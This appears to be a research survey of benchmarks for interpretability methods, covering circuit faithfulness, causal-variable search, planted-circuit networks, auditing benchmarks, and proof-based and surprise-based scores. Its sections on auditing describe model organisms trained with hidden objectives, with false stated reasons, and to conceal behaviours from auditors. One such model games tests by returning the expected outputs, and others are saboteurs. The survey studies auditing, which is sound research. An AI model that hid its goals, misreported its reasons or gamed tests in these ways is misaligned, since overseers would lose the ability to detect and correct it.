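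Three teams entered the circuit track, and one entered the causal-variable track. Arad and colleagues describe the gains as notable despite the small number of entries, and the leaderboard remains open. But four teams is few for a shared test, which is most useful when many groups compete on it, as they did on GLUE.

### A different ablation tests a different circuit

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that a circuit's faithfulness score can change greatly with seemingly minor details of the ablation, such as the replacement value and whether researchers ablate whole components or single connections. Papers that make different choices may therefore report very different scores for the same circuit.

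Part of the reason is that faithfulness depends on what the empty circuit does. In the earlier example, a lead of 2.4 gave a faithfulness of 0.9 because the empty circuit favoured "John" by 3. If the replacement values were averages over many sentences, the empty circuit would probably favour neither name, and the same lead of 2.4 out of 3 would give 0.8.

The choice of ablation also changes what the circuit has to do. Suppose the replacement values come from the sentence where Mary gives the apple. That sentence contains the same two names, so the replaced connections still indicate that the candidates are Mary and John, and the circuit only has to supply which name appears twice. If the values are instead averages over sentences about other people, the circuit has to carry the names too, so it needs more parts. Neither circuit is wrong, because the two ablations require them to do different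 things.

For example, Arad and colleagues report MIB results for two versions of EAP on GPT-2. The version that searches for circuits using averages had a CMD of 0.29, and the version that searches using counterfactual values had a CMD of 0.03. But the organisers tested both with counterfactual values, so the first version had searched for a circuit that would pass a different test.

MIB gives every entrant the same counterfactual for each example, which keeps comparisons consistent and removes one way for researchers to choose a test that favors their method. This is a reasonable rule for a leaderboard, but the chosen ablation may still be the wrong one, and a method could lose its lead under another.

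### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even with the ablation fixed, more than one circuit may reproduce a behaviour. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

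There are at least two natural ways to compute exclusive-or:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two algorithms give the same output for all four combinations of A and B, but only the first computes whether A and B are both true as a separate step. Méloux and colleagues found that changing the intermediate steps inside a network often fails to show which algorithm it uses. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several incompatible algorithms could pass the tests that intervene on internal values.

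On MIB, two entrants could tie at 0.02 on the leaderboard with circuits that share few connections. The organisers could measure the overlap between the circuits, but if it were low, they still wouldn't know which one the network uses. The network might even use both, with one as a backup for the other.

Méloux and colleagues offer two possible replies. If researchers only want to predict and control a model, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough, even if it isn't unique. If they want to know which algorithm the network actually uses, they need stricter criteria than the current ones. The first reply fits the pragmatic position of DeepMind's team. It is also easier to defend when explanations are tested on new inputs than when they are tested on the examples that produced them, since two explanations that agree on every sentence tried so far may disagree on the next.

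The experiments don't show how common the problem is in a language model. The networks had to be tiny for anyone to check all the candidates, and nobody can do the same for Llama-3.1.

### Finding the carried one

In the causal-variable track, the researcher begins with a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. To add 13 and 25, a person adds 3 and 5 to get 8, notes there is nothing to carry, and adds 1 and 2 to get 3. The hypothesis is that the model also represents whether there is a one to carry, and a method has to locate that representation inside the model.

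The test is an interchange intervention on both the hypothesis and the model:

1. Take a base sum, 13 + 25 = 38, which has no carry, and a counterfactual sum, 17 + 28 = 45, which has one.
2. In the hypothesis, work out the base sum but take the carry from the counterfactual. The last digit is still 8, and the first becomes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer should be 48.
3. Run the model on the base sum, and replace only the features that supposedly hold the carry with their values from the counterfactual sum.
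4. Count a success if the model answers 48.

**Interchange intervention accuracy** is the proportion of such trials in which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. The predicted answer, 48, is wrong for both of the original sums, so the model can't succeed by ignoring the change or repeating the counterfactual answer.

The features need not be individual coordinates of an activation. **Distributed alignment search** (DAS) learns a rotation of the space of activations, then swaps some of the rotated coordinates. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, and the carry depends on

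a = 0.6x + 0.8y

while everything else depends on

b = −0.8x + 0.6y

On the base sum, the activation is (1, 2), so a = 2.2 and b = 0.4. On the counterfactual sum, it is (4, 3), so a = 4.8 and b = −1.4. Replacing only a gives a = 4.8 and b = 0.4, and rotating back gives (2.56, 4.08). This changes both x and y but leaves b the same. Copying only x or only y would have changed part of the carry and part of everything else.

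DAS learns the rotation by making swaps on training pairs and adjusting the rotation until the model's answers match those the hypothesis predicts. It is therefore a supervised method, unlike an autoencoder.

### Average layer or best layer

Arad and colleagues list the original results alongside those from the competition. The methods in the middle three rows train a mask that selects which raw dimensions, principal components or autoencoder latents to swap. The last method has no features and swaps the entire activation. Each cell gives the average accuracy across layers, then the accuracy at the best layer, both in per cent. The first three columns are for Gemma-2. "Letter" is the option that the model prints in a multiple-choice question, "position" is the right answer's place in the list, and "continent" is a fact about a city from RAVEL.

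| Features | Letter | Position | Continent | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95, 97 | 77, 93 | 75, 85 | 31, 35 | 54, 65 |
| Raw dimensions | 84, 99 | 63, 84 | 66, 71 | 33, 43 | 47, 58 |
| Principal components | 57, 96 | 52, 81 | 63, 70 | 32, 44 | 37, 56 |
| Autoencoder latents | 73, 90 | 51, 65 | 64, 72 | 32, 44 | 38, 55 |
| Entire activation | 61, 100 | 44, 77 | 48, 62 | 29, 35 | 35, 45 |

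DAS usually does best. Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoder latents were no better than the raw dimensions of an activation. Comparing latents with raw dimensions is more informative than comparing them with DAS, because the first two methods trained a mask on the same labelled examples and differed only in what the mask could select. Latents were slightly ahead for continents at the best layer, 72 to 71, but far behind for the position of an answer. Mueller and colleagues also note that the latents' results ranged from close to the best method to close to the worst.

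If autoencoders divided activations into the variables a model uses, selecting a few latents should have been easier than selecting from raw dimensions. The results are evidence that these autoencoders don't do this for the variables tested. Latents could still be useful for discovering variables nobody has thought of, which MIB doesn't test.

The ranking can depend on whether scores are averaged across layers or taken from the best layer. For the printed letter, swapping the entire activation ranks second to last on average, with 61%, but first at the best layer, with 100%. On Qwen-2.5, the same method averages 35%, compared with 86% for DAS, but reaches 99% at the best layer, compared with 95% for DAS.

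This win probably reveals very little. In a late layer, the activation at the end of the prompt already contains the letter the model is about to print. Copying the whole activation from another question makes the model print that question's letter, as the hypothesis predicts, so the method succeeds without separating the letter from anything else. The multiple-choice test also has only 50 private questions, so small differences among scores near 100% could easily be noise.

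Averaging over layers has a different fault. If a model holds a variable in only a few layers, even a perfect method would fail in the others and get a low average. The best layer's score is more useful for finding out whether a variable is present anywhere. But the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and for variables close to the output, a method can score well by copying the answer.

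The carry was the hardest variable to find. On Gemma-2, DAS averaged 31%, barely above the 29% from swapping everything, and both reached 35% at the best layer. On Llama-3.1, DAS reached 65% at the best layer, which still leaves about a third of the trials unexplained.

It's hard to know whether the methods are the problem. Gemma-2 might represent the carry in a form that none of them can isolate, or it might add numbers without a carry. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that together usually produce the right answer. If that is true of Gemma-2, a method that finds no carry variable is correct but still gets a low score on the leaderboard. Unlike GLUE's organisers, MIB's don't know the right answer in advance, only which variable a sensible procedure would use.

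### How flexible the map may be

A team led by Lea Hirlimann, the only entrant in the competition's causal-variable track, tried to improve on DAS by making it more flexible. One of their methods adds a small neural network during training so that features can combine in ways a rotation doesn't allow. The other only passes the features through a tanh function.

Both did much better than DAS on RAVEL. Each averaged 70% for a city's country on Llama-3.1, compared with 58% for DAS. They gained less on multiple choice, and the tanh method averaged 53% for the carry, compared with 54% for DAS. The more flexible method was no better overall than the simpler one.

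Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods may find a variable that the model doesn't have. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which they cite, proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any neural network with any algorithm. In one experiment, Sutter, Minder and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary-and-John task using language models with random weights, which could not do the task and so had no mechanism for it.

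In the sum example, an activation that distinguishes 13 + 25 from every other sum contains enough information to calculate the carry, even if the model never does so. A flexible map could calculate the carry itself and store the result in a separate coordinate. When the researcher changes that coordinate, the map could translate the change back into whatever activation makes the model print 48, and the test would succeed because of the map's ability to add.

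Private test examples would expose a map that had memorised particular sums, but not one that had learned to carry, since that map would work on new sums too. Probes trained on activations pose the same problem, because a powerful probe may learn a property for itself instead of finding it in the model.

The usual reply is to restrict the map. DAS permits only rotations, which can't calculate, for example, whether two digits add up to ten or more. If swapping one rotated coordinate changes the answer as predicted, the result is due mostly to the model rather than the map. But this restriction assumes that models represent variables as directions. If Gemma-2 represents the carry in a more complicated form, DAS will miss it. A more complicated map might find it, but researchers would have less reason to believe the result. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled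 way to decide how much complexity to allow in return for higher accuracy.

Hirlimann's team used the extra network only during training, so the objection may apply less strongly to their entry than to Sutter and colleagues' maps. Arad and colleagues still ask for more controls to establish that the features belong to the model. One control would be to train the same map on a copy of the model with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did for autoencoders. If the map scores 83% on the trained model and 80% on the random one, little of the score comes from what the model learned. If the random model's score is only 20%, the result is much more convincing, although the map may still have found a variable that the trained model represents but doesn't use in its own calculation.

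## Models with a planted answer

Nobody knows the correct circuit for GPT-2 or Gemma, but researchers can build a model whose inner workings or hidden behaviours they chose, then score how well a method recovers them. Casper's team did this with trojans in image classifiers, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did something similar for autoencoders with artificial activations. AI safety researchers call a language model with a deliberately planted behaviour a **model organism**, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Results from planted models are useful only to the extent that they carry over to ordinary ones.

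### Circuits that somebody wrote

David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler for transformers, in 2023. Transformers are the type of network behind GPT-2 and other current language models. Tracr takes a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations match those of a transformer, and produces the weights of a transformer that runs the program. Because the weights come from the program instead of from training, the network's makers know what every component does.

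Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, object that these networks are very different from trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. A search method could do well just by finding the parts that aren't zero. Lindner's team tried compressing the activations to make them more realistic, but the components that were entirely zero stayed that way.

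Gupta and colleagues therefore use the compiled network as a teacher. They train a new transformer to carry out the same steps in the same places, giving it up to four attention heads per layer so that some heads have no part in the circuit. Their procedure is called **strict interchange intervention training**:

1. Match each component of the compiled network to a component in the same layer of the new one. Any components left over are outside the circuit.
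2. Take two inputs, a base and a source. Run both networks on the base, but give one matched component the value it has on the source. Penalise the new network if its output differs from the compiled network's.
3. Give a leftover component its value from the source. Penalise the new network if it no longer gives the right answer for the base.
4. Run the new network normally and penalise wrong answers.

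Training continues until the network passes the tests in steps 2 and 3 on every validation example. Gupta and colleagues added step 3, the "strict" part, to an earlier method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues.

A small example shows why step 3 is needed. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and the circuit has one component, a = 3x. Without step 3, training could also produce two components outside the circuit, b = x and c = 2 − x, with an output of a + b + c. The answers are always right because b and c add up to 2. Swapping a also gives the expected output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, the result is 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, the same as in the compiled network. But swapping only b gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, when the right answer for the base is 5, so the network relies on a component that the supposed ground truth leaves out. Gupta and colleagues found that this happened in practice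 when they omitted step 3, and that including it mostly fixed the problem.

Even then, the ground truth holds only for some kinds of ablation. A leftover component that always outputs 1 passes step 3, since swapping 1 for 1 changes nothing, but the network may still need that 1. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components with their average values, only those in the circuit mattered, but some of the others also mattered when they used zero instead. They concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

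The collection has 86 networks. For 85 of them the teacher is a compiled program, and the last has a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit.

### Scoring a method by its ranking of connections

A circuit-finding method is easy to score when the circuit is known. The method rates each connection, or edge, by how likely it is to belong to the circuit. Its AUROC, calculated as for fuzzing, is the share of pairs in which a true edge is rated above a false one. Suppose a network has seven edges, three of them in the circuit.

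| Edge | In the circuit? | Method's score |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | yes | 0.90 |
| A to C | no | 0.70 |
| B to D | yes | 0.60 |
| D to output | yes | 0.20 |
| B to C | no | 0.10 |
| C to D | no | 0.08 |
| C to output | no | 0.05 |

There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of a true edge and a false one. The true edge from A to B scores higher than all four false edges. The other two true edges each score higher than three false edges and lower than the fourth, which runs from A to C. The true edge therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

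AUROC doesn't require a cut-off, but it can be misleadingly high when most edges are false. In a network with 10 true edges and 1,000 false ones, a method might rank 20 false edges first, then the 10 true ones, then the rest. Each true edge ranks above 980 of the 1,000 false ones, so the AUROC is 0.98. But a circuit made of the 20 highest-scoring edges would contain no true edges.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC and EAP-IG, which also did well on MIB, performed best and were statistically indistinguishable. ACDC replaces the value of one connection at a time and discards the connection if the output barely changes. It clearly beat subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the components. It had been unclear which of these two was better, because an earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had traced by hand, found them about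 equally good.

Plain EAP did badly. Gupta and colleagues found that the slopes it relies on were very small in these networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. Since plain EAP had done well on GPT-2 in MIB, its poor result here may be partly due to how the networks were made.

To check how realistic their networks were, Gupta and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on some of the same tasks. The weights they compared were distributed similarly in both, and when ACDC removed parts, their networks reacted more like the ordinary transformers than Tracr's networks did. But their networks are tiny and each performs a single task, so Gupta and colleagues didn't try to evaluate sparse autoencoders on them.

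### Hidden rules and honest or dishonest reasons

If simply questioning a conversational language model reveals its planted rule, an interpretability tool has little to add, and an apparent gain from the tool may come from better questioning. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to distinguish these two sources of gain. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B 720 times, each time to make yes-or-no decisions using a different decision tree. Every input has ten labelled fields, and each tree depends on between one and four of them.

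In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. The hidden rule might be to violate it when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to give their true reason after each answer, a third learned to give only the answer, and the rest learned to give a false reason based on entirely different fields, such as an unauthorised user and a complex request.

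The auditor is a pair of language models. It is given ten random inputs with the audited model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 writes its guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of decisions the auditor predicted correctly, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. Random guessing would score about 50%.

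| What the auditor has besides the ten decisions | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Autoencoder latents | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

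When the models were honest, asking them worked best, but when they gave false reasons, it was slightly worse than having only the ten decisions. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each field, helped a little. Relevance patching, a refinement of gradients, helped more. The other tools gave no reliable benefit, including the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the tokens they would produce if they came from the last layer.

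Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that uses neither a language model nor an interpretability tool. It samples decision trees that fit the ten examples and combines their votes. It scored 77.1 on the models that gave no reasons. On the models that gave false reasons, it scored 78.5, compared with 78.7 for relevance patching. Knowing in advance that the rule is a small tree therefore helped nearly as much as the best interpretability tool. Nobody has such a hint about an ordinary model, but the comparison indicates how modest the gain from interpretability was.

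The lead was larger for naming the right fields, which seems to have been easier than identifying the thresholds. On a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields, relevance patching scored 78.4 on the models that gave no reasons, compared with 61.6 using the ten decisions alone.

Zhong and colleagues have a good explanation for why most tools failed. For 80 of the models, they measured how strongly each tool responded to each field and what that response depended on. Whether the field was in the rule accounted for 56% of the variation for relevance patching, 19% for gradients and at most about 2% for the others. The logit lens responded mainly to the field's name. It picked up what the model was reading, which would have been much the same whatever the planted rule. The autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because they came from Gemma Scope, so they had never been trained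 on models containing the rules.

The benchmark score was also hard to raise by trial and error. An automated research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variants of the auditor, and the best improved on relevance patching by only a point or two.

### Auditing games

A decision tree over ten labelled fields is much simpler than a hidden objective. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue one, which was to get high scores from the reward models that rate a model's answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams' techniques included autoencoders, but one model and four teams are too few to measure how much any technique helped. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because people who have been told the answer can't take part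 again.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a software agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. AuditBench provides a larger set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and disparaging AI regulation. Half the models learned their behaviour from transcripts that demonstrate it, and half from invented documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, using a milder method for half and a tougher one for the rest.

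The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a target model with or without an extra tool and then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right, which is fairly lenient. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. This tool had a second language model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format in which the target had learned to conceal the planted answer.

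The value of interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models trained on documents and then given the milder concealment training, the five tools that used the models' internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained on transcripts they made almost no difference, and after the tougher concealment training they lowered success by three or four points. Steering the target towards honesty lowered success the most, to 22.3% overall. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those.

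These figures are not a clean comparison between looking inside a model and asking it questions. When the investigator had to write its own openings, the text-completion tool and its relatives were no better than ordinary chat, so the gain came from the second model's help. The autoencoder and logit-lens tools had no such helper and reported on a standard set of 50 prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the support around a tool matters as much as the tool.

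The autoencoder did help in some cases. On one group of models that disparaged AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in 8 when guided by latents related to AI governance. Several other tools did better still, and two that only generated prompts reached 15. In another case, the investigator missed useful evidence from the autoencoder. The model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder surfaced latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

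AuditBench measures how often an investigator finds a fault known to be present. Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often the method wrongly flags a model without a fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without a fault. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

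### Detecting the planting instead of the behaviour

A more worrying possibility is that the tools find traces of the training rather than what it was meant to install. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text through models before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When they added its average difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a method for baking a cake.

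An agent given this kind of evidence for 33 planted models identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them, and for 82% without asking the model any questions. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Models that had gone through ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, showed little or no trace of this kind.

The likely cause is that all the fine-tuning texts were about the same subject. A model can do better on such data by favouring that subject all the time, even when the input doesn't mention it. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three they tested did better on ordinary text. A tool that finds the word "culinary" in such a model has detected that the model was fine-tuned on thousands of documents about cakes. A model that picked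 up a false belief about cakes from a few pages among billions might contain nothing comparable to detect.

Minder and colleagues suggest mixing unrelated text into the training data. When they mixed in an equal amount, their agents could identify little more than the broad subject, although some models also learned the planted facts less well. Later results make mixing look less dependable. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried the same one-to-one mixture in eight cases with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing made the planted behaviour clearly harder to find in two cases, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four.

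### Evidence on transfer

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether a tool's score on one planted model predicts its score on another with the same behaviour. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models: the false cake facts, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines. For each quirk they used seven training recipes, adjusted so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. If the tools were detecting only the behaviour, they should have done about equally well on all seven.

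How easily a tool found a quirk varied widely between recipes, and the easiest recipe for one quirk was often not the easiest for another. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so chance in training is unlikely to explain these differences. The most realistic recipe rewrote part of the original training data of OLMo, an open model, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else. On models trained this way, the activation oracles were right only 10.8% of the time.

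The researchers also passed quirks on by training a clean model on the outputs of a model with a planted quirk. The oracles' average accuracy fell from 41.1% on the original models to 16.3% on the copies. Perhaps a copy learns the quirk as part of the original's normal way of writing, without training on the odd, narrowly focused documents that leave a trace. All these models are small and their quirks trivial, but the results suggest that many published scores are too high.

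Zhong and colleagues defend planted models without claiming that real models contain decision trees. They argue that a tool that fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one, so failures are informative even if successes are not. Gupta and colleagues say much the same about InterpBench. This is reasonable as long as planted models are easier in every way that matters to the tool, but InterpBench's networks have tiny slopes that made them harder for plain EAP than GPT-2 was.

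Careless planting can also hide a behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models trained to answer only yes or no. Their chat quality had dropped to 86% of the original Gemma's, and a judge could easily tell their written reasoning from Gemma's. Some gave no explanation when asked for one. Retraining them on the same rules with a gentler method, which rewards preferred answers over rejected ones, repaired much of the damage. The logit lens then improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most, so damage from the original training may explain some of the logit lens's poor results on Pando.

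Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, where the logit lens worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. In medical models that they trained to be biased about patients, however, a better-preserved model revealed more of a planted racial bias but less of a planted gender bias. They stress that these are correlations and that a damaged model may differ in other ways too. Still, planting seems able to raise or lower a tool's score, which makes its effect hard to correct for.

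Most proposed remedies add variety. Sheshadri and colleagues want tools tested on models trained in many ways, because nobody knows which will resemble a future model with a real fault. Szablewski and colleagues would add copies trained on another model's outputs, and would require that the models being compared show the behaviour equally strongly. Wang and colleagues recommend averaging a planted model's weights with those of the original. For one of their medical models, a mix of 80% planted and 20% original weights showed the bias as often as the planted model did and kept more of its other abilities.

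None of this tests a tool on a fault that arose by itself. Anthropic's auditing agent provides a little evidence of that sort. Besides planted behaviours, it found some in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, such as what the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The agent found these by talking to the model, so the result isn't evidence about tools that examine a model's internals. It also can't be turned into a score like 7 out of 10, because nobody has a complete list of Claude 4's unplanned behaviours.

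## Scoring an explanation by proof length or description length

Researchers can judge an explanation without a planted answer by measuring how much work it saves. Someone who understands why a network is accurate should be able to prove its accuracy without checking every input, and someone who understands a set of activations should be able to describe them briefly. Neither idea depends on a particular task, so a score based on either could in principle apply to any explanation of any network.

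### Proving that a network is accurate

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns explanations into mathematical proofs. The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%, and the researchers proved lower bounds on this accuracy, such as "at least 95%". They judge a proof by its length and by the tightness of its bound, meaning how close the bound is to the real accuracy.

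The simplest proof runs the network on all 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 inputs, nearly 17 million. The bound is perfectly tight because it equals the network's accuracy. But the check takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations, and each additional number in the list multiplies that count by more than 64.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues looked at how the networks work. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to into the output. Suppose the input is 7, 23, 50, 12. The head takes a weighted average of its inputs, so a mixture of 7 and 23 can't interfere with the right answer more than the worse of the two would alone. If the network answers 50 for both 7, 7, 50, 12 and 23, 23, 50, 12, it will also answer 50 for the original input. The proof therefore only has to cover combinations of three values: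 the largest number, the last number (where the network gives its answer) and one other number. This takes about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average.

The other 100 of their 102 proof strategies consider only two values at a time. They rely on the whole explanation and assume the worst case for anything it leaves out. Suppose the explained part of the network puts the right answer ahead by 3, and two leftover parts can each cut that lead by up to 2. They may never both do so on the same input, but unless someone can prove this, the proof has to allow for a lead of −1 and count the input as an error. In one attempt, these allowances grew orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing. The best of the shorter proofs in the main comparison guaranteed 70.2% accuracy.

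Gross and colleagues call the approach "a metric on the quality of mechanistic understanding", and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise recommends it for testing explanations that researchers found by other methods. Some evidence supports this. Many of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number. At the same proof length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks where this assumption was closer to the truth, although the clearest trend accounted for only 41% of the variation. The proof strategies also worked on 604 other networks. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the proof from three values took under two minutes and guaranteed at least 88.4% accuracy.

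The bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. One algebraic trick for bounding a sum raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with a proof of about the same length. The trick works because some of the network's components barely vary, but a researcher could know this and still not think of the trick.

### Length and tightness need an exchange rate

Proof length and tightness are still two numbers, so combining them into one score requires deciding how much guaranteed accuracy a shorter proof is worth. Each score in the table is the guaranteed percentage minus a penalty for every doubling of proof length. The penalties are invented. The trivial proof, which guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0%, is counted as one operation long.

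| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | **95.2** | 52.9 | −370 |
| Three values | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 92.8 | **70.3** | −155 |
| Two values | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 68.1 | 49.2 | −140 |
| Trivial | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | **0** |

A different proof scores highest under each penalty. The proof from two values never does, but it would if the penalty were one point per million operations, with 68.1 against 61.7 for the proof from three values. Nothing about the networks gives a reason to prefer one penalty over another.

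Tightness alone can't replace the pair either. Across all the strategies, Gross and colleagues found that proofs using more understanding had looser bounds because they were shorter.

Proof length isn't entirely well defined. Each proof has two parts: a general theorem about every network with this design, and a calculation on one particular network. Gross and colleagues count only the calculation, since they expect any reasonable theorem to be much shorter than the calculation. This is fine for their own proofs, but in a competition someone could do the brute-force check beforehand and state the result as a theorem about networks with exactly those weights. To prevent this, the organisers would have to count the theorem's proof as well, and its length would depend on the formal language and on which earlier results entrants could use for free.

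### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever be practical for large networks. Its main reason, given in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), is that a proof has to rule out every accidental interaction between parts of the network, and it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though it is a sensible guess. ARC would accept such guesses as part of an explanation and revise them if someone points out a pattern. It applied this approach to one of the networks that pick the largest number, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

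ARC scores these explanations with a sum:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left once the explanation is given

Both parts are in bits, so adding them requires no conversion factor. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, which is 1 bit for a fair coin landing heads and 3 bits for a one-in-eight chance.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves read the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs.

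| What the explanation points out | Surprise of explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each "true" is as surprising as a coin toss, so the 256 outputs have a total surprise of 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, which reduces the total to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR and not an AND takes 1 bit. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other, so one of them is always true.

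The pattern of NOT gates is essential to that explanation, but when a researcher first notices it, the total falls by less than a tenth of a bit. A researcher who kept only ideas that clearly improved the score might discard the pattern.

The total also depends on what else the circuit could have been. If its designer had chosen from four equally likely kinds of gate, identifying the final OR would take 2 bits, and so would identifying each of the seven matching pairs of gates. The best explanation would then total 2 + 15 + 14 = 31 bits instead of 23. ARC also treats the layout as given and adds no bits for noticing that both halves read the same inputs. These choices are easy to make for a circuit whose designer described how he built it, but there is no agreed list of alternatives for a trained language model.

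### Very small trained networks

ARC applied surprise accounting to networks in *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. This gives the score a natural target, although ARC can only estimate this number of bits.

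The researchers worked mostly on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest reads two numbers, has 10 parameters and is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. Its output is a simple weighted difference of the two inputs in each of six regions. The explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the parameters, 4 bits for which weight is larger in each of four regions, and 22 bits for the near equality of the weights in the other two. This adds up to about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the optimisation done in training, because training probably had to make those weights nearly equal.

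ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands a 32-parameter network too, but not one with 432 parameters. GPT-2 small has about 124 million. ARC worked out what five of the 432-parameter network's 16 neurons do, and used the idea to build a larger network by hand that was right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the original. Olah and colleagues counted a hand-built replacement as evidence that they understood their curve detectors. ARC uses a stricter standard and doesn't count the 432-parameter network as understood, because it couldn't turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

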